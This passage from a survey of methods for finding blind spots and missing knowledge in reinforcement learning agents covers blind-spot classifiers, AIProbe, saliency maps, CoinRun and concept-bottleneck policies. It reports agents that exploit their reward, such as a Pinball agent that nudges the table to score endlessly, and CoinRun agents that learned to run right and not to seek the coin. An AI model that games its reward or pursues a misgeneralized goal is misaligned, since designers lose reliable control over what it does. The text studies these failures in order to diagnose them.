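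| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With random situations and a strict oracle, the classifier has an F1 score of 0.99, even on states the oracle never labelled. With demonstrations or corrections, the score drops to about 0.46. A score of 0.46 could mean that the classifier finds only 30% of the blind spots but raises no false alarms, or that it finds all of them but only 30% of its alarms are correct. These two classifiers would behave very differently in a car, and F1 alone does not distinguish them.

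The scores are about as low on states that the oracle did label, so the problem arises before the classifier has to generalise, and it comes from the oracle's skill. A good Catcher player keeps away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain hardly any situations near it, and those are the situations the trained controller will get into. Strict corrections have much the same effect, because they stop the controller at its first step in the wrong direction and send it along the route that a demonstration would have taken. A lenient supervisor lets the controller get closer before stepping in, and its corrections are far more informative than its demonstrations. Something similar probably applies to cars. If an instructor pulls over early for every siren, there is no record of what the car would do with an ambulance right behind it.

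### Asking for help

A map of blind spots can be useful even if nobody can explain it, because the controller can ask the oracle for an action whenever it enters a flagged state. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried this in both games. In FlappyBird, the controllers earned these rewards, with the share of the time they asked for help in brackets:

| When the controller asks | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
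|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.69 (100%) | 12.66 (100%) |
| Never | −318.77 (0%) | −316.17 (0%) |
| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 (25%) | −373.46 (5%) |
| Map from unreviewed demonstrations | −197.84 (20%) | −186.46 (23%) |
| Map from corrections | −147.21 (21%) | −125.44 (14%) |

With the lenient oracle's corrections, the controller asks for help 14% of the time and closes about 58% of the gap in score between never asking and always asking. That is a lot of benefit for little help, but its score of −125 is still poor compared with the roughly 13 it scores when it always asks.

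The map built from the lenient oracle's reviewed demonstrations makes the controller do worse than one that never asks. The review marks the early situations as safe, so the controller does not ask there, keeps flying high and incurs heavy penalties. Although the review improves the labels, they cover the wrong situations, and the controller does better with the unreviewed map. That map contains more false alarms, which make the controller cautious enough to avoid some of the penalties.

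This method lets designers predict an error, which is only one step toward understanding it. With the Catcher map, they would know to watch the right half of the screen, much as an engineer might know that a car misbehaves on the street past the hospital. They would still have to look at the fruit themselves to work out the cause.

The follow-up by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, drops the assumptions that the oracle demonstrates perfectly and that the controller has learned the best policy for its simulator. Imperfect demonstrations helped to separate safe regions from blind spots because their labels were more varied, which fits the trouble with the skilful Catcher player. An imperfect controller led to more flagged states and hence to more caution. With both assumptions relaxed, the results were as good as before and occasionally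 better. The paper also improves the data by adding a few corrections to the demonstrations and by applying the label from a correction to states that the controller would probably have reached next.

The controller cannot always detect its own errors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper that methods for estimating a network's uncertainty or detecting unusual inputs need the features that are missing in a blind spot. The controller's estimated uncertainty can therefore be low where it is wrong.

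### Naming the hidden feature

Predictions of where a controller is likely to err would be more useful if they also showed what information it lacks. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and Nushi, 2019) describes a method that tries to identify this information. The method first learns from human demonstrations which features people use that the controller lacks, then trains the model of blind spots. If drivers act differently when there is a siren and the controller has no input for sound, the siren is a candidate for the missing feature. Imitation learning can only identify features that are in the recordings, so someone must have thought to record sound.

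In 2021, Ramakrishnan and colleagues published a Bayesian model that compares hidden features and random slips as explanations for an agent's recorded errors. In one example, a colour-blind agent moves on a grid of 100 squares containing one object, which it should collect if green and avoid if red. The agent receives its distance to the object in both directions but not the object's colour. It acts as if every object were green, and it moves at random 10% of the time. From 100 recorded moves, the method gave a 70% probability to the correct answer, that only colour was hidden.

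The method estimated the slip rate poorly, putting it at 40%, the highest value the model allowed, because frequent slips make almost any series of moves easier to explain. Leaving slips almost entirely out of the model was worse. When the agent moved at random 30% of the time but the model had to assume a rate of 1%, the method attributed the random moves to additional blind spots. An engineer who relied on that result would add sensors to a machine that mainly needed steadier control.

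The method also estimates what an actor assumes about a feature it cannot observe. It assigned about 80% of the probability to an agent that assumes green. Saying that the agent acts as if everything were green comes closer to giving the cause of a particular decision than saying that it cannot see colour. But the estimate does not distinguish an agent that assumes green eight times out of ten from one that weighs the odds every time, and the simulated agent did neither.

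Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested the model on people in a mock kitchen. Participants studied the recipes for three dishes for two minutes, then prepared 25 dishes from memory, looking briefly at the menu after every five. Nothing in the kitchen distinguished salt from sugar. About 24% of the recorded actions were errors. Mix-ups of salt and sugar accounted for roughly 7 of those percentage points, and forgetting, carelessness and similar lapses for the other 17.

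The task was to infer which of 14 ingredient locations a participant could not identify. With at most three unknown locations, there are 470 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. The method was right about 30% of the time, and it correctly inferred that people most likely mistook the salt for sugar. A designer who relied on it would usually have the wrong list of unidentified ingredients, even though the model was given the recipes, the true contents of every location and a record of which actions were mistakes.

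This method gets as far as naming the missing fact, which helps designers choose a repair. They can add a sensor or a label for something hidden, or use practice or reminders to reduce slips. The method can only name features on the observer's list, so it suits designers who know of several omissions and want to find out which one caused an error. If the cause is an omission that nobody has listed, the colour-blind test suggests that the model may well classify the error as a random slip.

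### Ruling out impossible tasks

Mehta and colleagues use a testing program called AIProbe to check whether a failed task was possible. A person first writes a file listing the adjustable properties of the environment, its objects and the agent, with a permitted range for each. AIProbe divides each range into equal bins and draws values from all of them, a method called Latin hypercube sampling. In a grid world with lava, for example, it varies the size of the grid and the number of lava tiles, and then, for each grid, the positions of the lava, the start and the goal. The January 2026 version of the paper reports on 10,000 combinations of environment and task per run.

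A separate planner then attempts each task. It can take the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's model or reward. The planner estimates how far away the goal is, tries random sequences of about that many actions in the simulator, and goes back a step if it reaches a failure state such as lava. If it finds no solution, a more thorough search checks whether the task is impossible. The agent is at fault if it fails to reach the goal but the planner succeeds, and the environment is at fault if the planner can't reach the goal either.

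In the lava world, an agent with an accurate model failed an average of 6,815 of the 10,000 tasks, and every task it failed was impossible. Someone who only counted failures would have wrongly concluded that the agent was faulty.

Mehta and colleagues then damaged the agents on purpose. They removed an important input, made the reward inaccurate, or did both. In cooperative navigation, where three agents must occupy three landmarks without colliding, the missing input was the position of the other agents, and the reward lost its penalty for collisions. In a simulated system for avoiding aircraft collisions, called ACAS Xu, the agent lost the distance to the other aircraft, and the new reward gave distance the wrong weight. The table gives the average number of tasks in which the planner succeeded and the agent did not:

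| Domain | Solvable tasks | Intact agent | Input missing | Reward inaccurate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 9,939 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| Lava | 3,185 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |

In three of the four domains, the agent's behaviour clearly shows that it is damaged, but not what type of damage it has. The lava agent, which plans from a model of the grid instead of learning a policy, fails in the same number of tasks whether it lacks the lava feature, the penalty for lava or both. This experiment confirms the argument that the same behaviour can have different causes. In Flappy Bird, two defects together produce fewer failures than either alone.

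The ACAS Xu result is stranger because the damaged agents fail less often than the intact one. Mehta and colleagues found in their logs that the damaged agents flew faster and covered more distance, which took them out of danger. So a controller can lack something important and still do better on the test, at least if the test counts only collisions. However, the size of this effect is doubtful because elsewhere the paper gives the intact agent's total failures as about 54 in one comparison and about 483 in another. With the lower figure, the damaged agents would fail more often than the intact one.

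The planner limits where AIProbe can be used. In Flappy Bird, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, so nobody knows what was at fault for failures in those. It didn't work at all for a two-legged walking robot, because the search requires that the same actions always have the same result, and the physics simulation was slightly random. That requirement is also hard to meet in driving, where other road users are unpredictable.

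"Agent error" is also a harsh verdict. The planner can step into the lava, go back and try another way, which no car can do at a junction. An agent that did as well as its inputs allowed would still be judged at fault if some sequence of actions, found by trial and error, would have worked. This is useful to designers who are looking for missing knowledge, because failures caused by gaps in the agent's inputs still count as agent errors. But the verdict does not mean that better training would have helped.

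AIProbe finds situations in which the agent fails although success was possible. These help designers predict failures and rule out the explanation that the task was impossible. Mehta and colleagues say that AIProbe deliberately does not locate the faulty part of the model or the training, which they regard as a later step. The test simulator must also contain whatever training lacked. For instance, AIProbe receives, with each task, a list of failure states that includes lava. In a simulator without ambulances, the car would pass because neither it nor the planner could fail to make way for one.

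As an alternative to sampling evenly, Mehta and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, propose 10,000 combinations in which the agent would probably fail. The intact ACAS Xu agent failed in 4,890 of them, about ten times as many as with AIProbe's own combinations, although GPT-4o's covered a smaller part of the possible situations. In the lava world, the intact agent failed in 8,793 of the proposed tasks, presumably because most were impossible. A language model trained on text about traffic could perhaps suggest ambulances to designers who forgot them. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured failures and coverage in domains whose objects the researchers had already chosen.

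### Faults in carrying out an action

A car may also fail to pull over because its steering is broken. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, define the problem of finding such faults from a record of the states a system went through. The diagnoser has the policy and a simulator of normal operation. It estimates how likely the recorded states are if the system carried out the actions the policy chose. If they are too unlikely, at least one action must have failed, and the task is to find out which.

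When the policy and environment are deterministic and the record is complete, the diagnoser can simply look up the action that the policy chooses in a recorded state, simulate it, and compare the result with the next recorded state. Randomness, gaps in the record and intermittent faults make this harder. A diagnosis may identify only the faulty action. If the diagnoser has a model of such faults, the diagnosis may also describe how the action goes wrong, for example that "left" sometimes comes out as "right". Natan and colleagues provide recorded runs with artificial faults from seven standard environments, including Pong and a simulated taxi, as material for future methods. They do not yet report how well any method diagnoses these faults.

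This kind of diagnosis targets different errors from the blind-spot experiments. The car that ignores an ambulance carries out every action its policy selects and moves as the simulator predicts, so by this definition there is nothing to diagnose. If the simulator had instead left out icy roads, the car would slide where the simulation predicts a turn. The check would detect the mismatch but wrongly identify the steering as the cause, when the error is in the simulator. The method finds the cause of a failure only if the simulator is right about the world, but when knowledge is missing, it is often missing from the simulator.

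A mismatch between simulation and record could still be a valuable clue to an omission nobody had thought of, because it appears even if no one suspects ice. But designers would have to consider the simulator as a possible source of the mismatch, and the definition by Natan and colleagues does not include the simulator.

### Changing the world until the behaviour fits

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, explain surprising behaviour by searching for a change to the environment that would stop it. In their example, an observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The explainer, a third party with a model of the environment, lets the taxi pass through walls and trains it again. The taxi still makes the detour, so the walls are not the reason. The explainer then removes the need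 for fuel and trains the taxi again, and it drives straight to the passenger. The taxi had been going to a filling station, and the observer did not know that it needed fuel.

The explainer has a model M of the environment, a set of permitted changes, and the expected policy, which may cover only some states. It searches for the shortest series of permitted changes that turns M into an environment M′ where the retrained agent takes the expected action in every state the expected policy covers. The changes must be restricted because, as Finkelstein and colleagues point out, unlimited relabelling of states and actions can make any policy match any other, and such a match would explain nothing.

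The tests used 12 simulated environments and series of up to three changes. The changes included ignoring a feature, dropping a condition for an action, and treating a random outcome as certain. A full search, which tried the shortest series first, matched the expected behaviour best but was slow. A faster version starts each training run from the policy it already has and tries changes in groups, discarding a group if the behaviour stays the same. In one environment, the full search took more than seven times as long as the faster version. The faster version matched at least 84% of the expected actions in every environment.

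Here the agent has the fact and the observer lacks it, so the method as tested does not address missing knowledge in a controller. Reversing it seems possible, though Finkelstein and colleagues did not try this. Suppose designers expect a car to make way for an ambulance, and it doesn't. They add ambulances to the simulator and retrain the car, but it still drives on, because making way earns no reward. They add a penalty for blocking an ambulance. Now the car pulls over either for every large van or for nothing at all, depending on how common ambulances are. It behaves as expected only when they also add the type of vehicle to its inputs. From these three changes, the designers learn which fact was missing and that it was missing from the scenes, the reward and the inputs. They also have a tested repair. None of the other methods that work from behaviour provides all of this, and this one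 does because it changes the training as well as observing the result.

With 20 candidate changes, there are 1,350 ways to combine up to three of them, and each may need its own training run. For a policy like the one from Tartu, a single run can require centuries of simulated driving. "Add ambulances" must also be among the 20 candidates, so the search helps designers who have a list of known omissions but don't know which of them matter. The search can also stop too early, because if two changes both produce the expected behaviour in the states the designers specified, it selects the shorter one, whether or not that change describes what went wrong.

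In the published tests, Finkelstein and colleagues generated the expectations with a planning program, not from people. The program lacked some of the environment's features, such as the need for fuel. They left translating the changes into ordinary language to later work.

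## Looking inside game-playing agents

A self-driving car may ignore an ambulance's flashing lights even when they appear in its camera image, because using them never helped it in training. Behavioural tests can show that the car doesn't respond to the lights, but rarely what it responds to instead. To find that out, researchers look inside the network. They have mostly done this with agents that play video games, where nearly everything that matters is on the screen and researchers can check an explanation by changing the game.

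### Tracing a decision back to pixels

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use a kind of attribution called layer-wise relevance propagation. It begins with the network's output for one image, for example a score of 6 for "horse", and divides that score among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. Those neurons pass on their shares in the same way until the score reaches the pixels. If R_j is the relevance of neuron j, and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to it, then

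R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j.

A neuron with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 divides its relevance in proportion to their contributions, passing 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The scores of all the pixels add up to the original output, and colouring each pixel by its score gives a heatmap. Gradient methods instead measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly.

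The best-known result concerns two image classifiers and a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers recognised horses accurately in the usual test. The heatmap for the first, a deep network, covered the horse and its rider. The heatmap for the second, an older design called a Fisher vector classifier, covered the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the second classifier's decision weakened considerably, while the first's was almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the second classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They named such behaviour after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

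Nobody had planned this omission. The photographs came from a popular benchmark whose users had overlooked the tags. The heatmap helped uncover the tags, which the designers did not know about, by highlighting the corner where they appeared. A person still had to work out from that corner the missing fact that horses elsewhere come without tags.

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that shrinks them, groups similar ones and shows the groups to a person. For the horse pictures it found four groups: horses and riders, hurdles and similar scenery, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide pictures. The program also exposed a fault in the deep network, which had looked sound. Some of the network's "aeroplane" decisions depended on the padding added to make pictures square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. People had already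 looked through heatmaps for all 20 types of object without noticing this.

### Pinball and Breakout

The same paper examines networks that play Atari games from the last four frames on the screen. One network beat human players at *Video Pinball*, yet its heatmaps never highlighted the flippers. Recorded games showed that it moved the ball by nudging the table instead. It guided the ball through one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then back and forth over another to score without end. The Atari program penalises a player who nudges too often, but the network learned to stay within the limit. A few strong shoves would end the turn on a real table, so this high-scoring policy would probably fail there.

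In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, the network sometimes stopped playing. Late in one game, it missed the ball and kept choosing "right" even though the paddle was already half hidden at the right edge. Nothing on the screen changed, so the network received the same images and chose the same action forever. The relevance of the paddle had peaked about ten steps before the deadlock and then fallen to almost nothing. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network had trained too little with a nearly empty wall. During normal play, one move in ten was random, which usually broke the deadlock. Training the network more often with a nearly empty wall would test their explanation.

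As the network trained on *Breakout*, relevance in the heatmaps moved from the ball to the paddle and then to the corners, where the network dug tunnels through the bricks so that the ball could bounce around behind them. Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret this as the network developing a strategy. Their interpretation relies on heatmaps and on watching the game, whereas they tested their account of the copyright tag by cutting and pasting the tag.

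### What happens when the tunnel moves

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the tunnel explanation on another *Breakout* agent, using three other kinds of heatmap, or *saliency map*. One kind blurs a patch of the screen and measures how much the network's output changes. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel should stand out wherever it was. Using a version of the game that let them position every object, they shifted the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent's apparent attention to tunnels depended heavily on their location.

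Atrey and colleagues ran their second test on *Amidar*, a game resembling *Pac-Man*, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. They froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less, to differing degrees, usually because it died early. Although its play had changed, the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in the normal game.

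The researchers also thought, from watching the maps, that enemies became more salient as they approached. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between distance and salience, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference.

In 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game agents, Atrey and colleagues counted 46 claims about what an agent was doing. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. The researchers advise using the maps to form hypotheses and changing the game to test them.

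This criticism is persuasive, though the tunnel experiment does not prove that the maps were wrong. An agent that had learned about tunnels on only one side of the screen would produce maps like these, and they would be accurate. The mistake would be the phrase "aims at tunnels", which covers situations that the agent never learned to handle. In *Amidar*, too, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, which few people would have guessed, but it did not show how the agent used the score or what would happen if the score changed.

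### Editing the network

A more direct reply to the criticism is to test an explanation on the network itself. A team of researchers did this in 2020 with CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. A program generates each level, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. The team's network received one small image at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. It produced a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward, called the *value*. In this game, the value amounts to the estimated chance of finishing the level, reduced slightly for the time it will take.

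The team computed attribution from a hidden layer instead of from the pixels, because one layer in the middle of the network responded to whole objects. Let A(x) be the activity of that layer for image x, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns this activity into the value. The method, called integrated gradients, raises the activity from zero to A(x) and adds up the effect of each part along the way:

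attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The entries add up to F(A(x)) − F(0), so they account for the entire difference in value from a silent layer. Suppose the value rises as a coin detector's activity goes from 0 to 1 and then levels off. If the activity is 2, a small change has no effect, and a plain gradient would give the coin no credit. The integrated version gives it credit for the whole rise.

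This layer has 32 channels at every position in the image, too many to follow by eye. The team reduced them with *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates a large table of numbers by adding together a few patterns, never subtracting them. For larger networks, researchers now often use sparse autoencoders for a similar purpose. Four patterns were enough for one display, and the team named them by looking at the pieces of screen that activated each one most: buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the character or an enemy moving right. Coloured circles showed where each pattern raised or lowered the value.

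The trained network failed about one level in 200. The team went through some of these failures step by step and could usually find a reason. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The character drifted too far right, and the saw reappeared too late to avoid. While the saw was hidden, the image looked the same as it would have without a saw, so analyzing that image alone could not have revealed it. The researchers understood the failure because they had the earlier frames. In another case, the platform where the character was going to land dropped out of view. Bad luck also often played a part, since the network picks its actions partly at random. The team chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how often such a diagnosis succeeds.

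The interface also revealed mistakes in perception. The value once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. Another time it dropped from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network misidentified its own crouching character as a buzzsaw.

To test whether the buzzsaw pattern really was how the network detected buzzsaws, the team removed it. If v is the pattern's direction in the layer's activity, multiplying by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖² deletes that direction and leaves the others alone. They built this multiplication into the weights of the next layer, did the same in a separate copy for enemies moving left, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each version failed, by cause:

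| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits caused the predicted failures and few others, which is much stronger evidence than a convincing picture. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the rise in the third column. The explanation is incomplete, though. The last row shows that with the pattern removed, the network still avoided many buzzsaws that it hit when they were invisible, so it must have had other ways of detecting them. Repeated edits made it at most about half blind to buzzsaws before its other abilities suffered.

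### Narrow training is harder to read

The same team suspected that they could interpret the network only because its training levels had been so varied. They trained further networks on fewer levels, and two researchers judged how many of the resulting features made sense. The table averages the results for two networks at each setting and, in the last column, for both judges:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
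|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All of these networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. The network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level takes, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The judgements were subjective, and the two researchers' figures for one of the 100-level networks were 52.5% and 8.75%. They could also partly guess which network they were looking at. The team called its hypothesis "highly unproven".

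If this is right, designers may find it hardest to explain the controllers that most need explaining. When features make no sense, designers can at least take that as a warning. Training that varies in almost every respect but one is worse, because the features may then look sensible and give no warning.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun was designed to measure how well agents cope with new levels. Its designers varied the layout and the obstacles but always put the coin at the far right, so an agent could succeed either by seeking the coin or by moving right. The 2020 network had a clear coin feature, which usually raised the network's value estimate. Anyone looking at the display would conclude that the agent was seeking the coin.

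The team noticed that attribution sometimes had the wrong sign, and suggested a reason. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2 points there, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Which of these it does makes almost no difference during training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained agents on 100,000 levels of a later version of the game, with the coin always beside the wall at the right end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct and the coin was on the screen, but the training levels never required the agents to choose between going right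 and going to the coin.

Counting coins can hide this fault. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the same training got 59.13% of randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent got 55.50%. The small difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, since most of the coins were on its way.

Langosco and colleagues found that the fault became much rarer when they randomized the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then handle coins anywhere. Designers who know what to vary can therefore repair the fault with a small change to the training levels.

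Finding out what the agent had learned was harder. The agent had two connected networks: an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of a situation and guides the actor's training. On 950 images, the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was present, with no discernible difference between the two cases. An attribution map of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Langosco and colleagues concede that, from the map alone, the coin might still have mattered somewhat, and only the comparison of images with and without coins settled the question.

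They then made the end wall passable. The actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. If it had been heading for the wall, it should have stopped there, where the critic's value was highest. So the critic favoured the wall, the actor favoured moving right, and neither favoured the coin. An engineer who explained the agent's actions from the critic alone would have been wrong.

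Even "move right" is only the simplest description that fits the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues say that other goals might also explain it, and that showing a plausible one was enough for their purposes. They offer a formal test of whether an agent has a goal, which compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were a device following an arbitrary rule. The test worked on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, but the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

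In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training levels and the reward were consistent with either choice, so a designer who looked only at them could not have known that the agent would usually favour colour over shape.

### Policies that people can read

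Designers can build a controller whose steps are readable from the start, instead of interpreting a network afterwards. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers that pass every decision through a *concept bottleneck*, a layer that contains only facts in human terms. A program first lists the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from the relations, and an algorithm converts it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In a skiing game, for instance, the controller turns right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. Across nine Atari games, these controllers did about as well as ordinary deep networks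 with the same amount of training.

The tree for *Pong*, a simple table tennis game, unexpectedly moved the controller's paddle according to the distance to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle more reliable to follow. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the controller's score fell to the level of random play.

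Deep networks failed in the same way, although their heatmaps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person would expect. The maps were not exactly false, but they did not show that the networks would fail with only the ball to go on.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired their controller by removing the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. It could then play whether or not the opponent was visible. Its score in the normal game was 17.2 out of a possible 21 before the repair and 17.5 after, so the fault could not have been found from the score alone.

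The discovery matters here because the researchers had not known about the link between paddle and ball, as they would have if they had hidden a fact to test whether their method could recover it. A readable policy led them to an omission they had not considered, that training had included no opponent that didn't track the ball. As with the copyright tag, they could see only the misleading cue that the controller used, and then had to ask why it worked and what would happen without it.

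A readable policy lets people compare the controller's list of facts with their own, so it can't reveal a variable missing from both. In *Pong*, the ball was on the list of objects but was not used in the tree. Because the tree showed every test behind a decision, anyone who knew the game could see that the ball was missing from those tests. A variable that is not on the list can't appear in the tree at all. Delfosse and colleagues mention that their concepts do not include the maze in *MsPacman*. A reader who knows that game would notice that the tree contains no tests for walls, but a reader who had not thought of walls would find a seemingly complete set of tests about ghosts and dots.

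The approach also relied on a nearly error-free list of objects from the game's memory, which a car would not have. When the researchers added errors to the positions and dropped 5% of the objects, versions with a neural network in place of the tree still learned comparable policies in eight of the nine games. Repairing a reward was less straightforward. In the skiing game, an extra reward for being near the flags led the skier to stop between them, so the researchers had to add another reward for speed.

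### Later work on game agents

*Pong* has since become a standard test case. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a network that receives the positions of the paddles and ball as numbers. Training removes connections until only 37 parameters remain, and the network still wins 21 points. It is small enough that its reliance on the opponent is visible in the network itself. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) stresses that describing the screen as objects does not break the correlation between paddle and ball. A readable controller learns the same shortcut as an unreadable one, and its only advantage is that someone can find the shortcut.

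Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such shortcuts in 17 games. They altered the games in ways that should make them easier or at least no harder. In one altered game, the player crosses a motorway where all the cars stand still. Every type of agent did worse overall on the altered games. Concept-bottleneck agents lost the least, about 20%, and one deep network still scored above the human level on average. To check that the changes were harmless, the researchers had 128 people practise a game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both versions. They report that people adapted far better than the agents.

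Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but a lower score does not always prove this. A screen without an opponent is unlike anything in training, and that alone might make the network's output close to arbitrary. Their other *Pong* variation is more informative because it keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving while the ball approaches the agent, so only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is gone.

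Designers can hide a misleading cue from the learner, but only if they already know what it is. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) masks parts of the screen in 12 Atari games to keep the learner from using misleading features. In *Pong*, the demonstrator constantly checks the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle, neither of which is necessary for winning. The masking leaves the learner without information that the demonstrator used.

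Some agents learn a separate model that predicts what the game will do next, and train partly on its predictions. That model may not show what the agent knows. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested the models of five such agents separately from the agents and found them weak even where the agents played well. The same gap was widespread across 26 games. These results don't contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which concerns a model that someone computes from an agent's choices. But an error in the learned model may not be an error in the policy, so designers who found no trace of the ball in the model would still have to check whether the agent could hit it.

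## Looking inside robot policies

A game-playing agent only has to choose among a few buttons, but a kitchen robot has to turn camera images and a sentence such as "put the bowl on the plate" into arm movements. Many robots now do this with a *vision-language-action policy*. To build one, engineers take a network already trained on pictures and text from the internet and train it further on recorded demonstrations. The policy learns how to move from the demonstrations, so it may still lack knowledge of its environment even though its internet training covers a great deal about bowls and plates.

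### How these policies work and why they break

The policy divides each camera image into small patches. It turns every patch and every word of the instruction into a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates these lists, combining information from all of them. The numbers in a layer at a given moment are its activity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares several designs for turning this activity into a movement. Some policies compute the movement within the same network. Others, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, add a second network called an *action expert*, which starts with random numbers and uses the first network's activity to refine them into a short series of movements. The robot carries these out, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

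After training on demonstrations, such policies succeed in over 90% of attempts at LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. Grant and colleagues cite a test in which moving the objects slightly cut the success rate of two policies to 0% on every task and that of π0.5 to 38% at best.

The cause may be ambiguity in the demonstrations. If the basket was always in the same place, "move to the basket" and "move to this point above the table" describe the same recorded movements, just as "go to the coin" and "move right" described the same play in CoinRun. A fixed camera creates a similar ambiguity, because the network can learn to match a bowl's position in the image to a particular reach. If someone then shifts the camera, the bowl appears elsewhere in the image and the arm reaches for the wrong place.

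The new image usually still shows the bowl, so this isn't state aliasing. The policy lacked experience of scenes in which the bowl was away from its usual position. The designers know that they used one camera and one layout, but they may not know what the policy learned as a result.

### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues tested whether a policy's activity represents a task or a path through space. They recorded the activity during a successful attempt at task A, then started the policy on task B, with a different scene and instruction. At every time step t, they overwrote the activity H in certain layers with the recording:

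H_t(B) ← H_t(A).

In π0.5, researchers inserted activity from task A into the last two of the action expert's 18 layers while the robot was attempting task B. The arm repeated task A's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, reaching for places where task A's objects would have been, and completed task B in only 2.6%. Inserting random activity of the same strength had no such effect. This suggests that the activity encoded specific movements rather than a goal such as "pick up the bowl", which might have led the arm to look for the bowl in the new scene.

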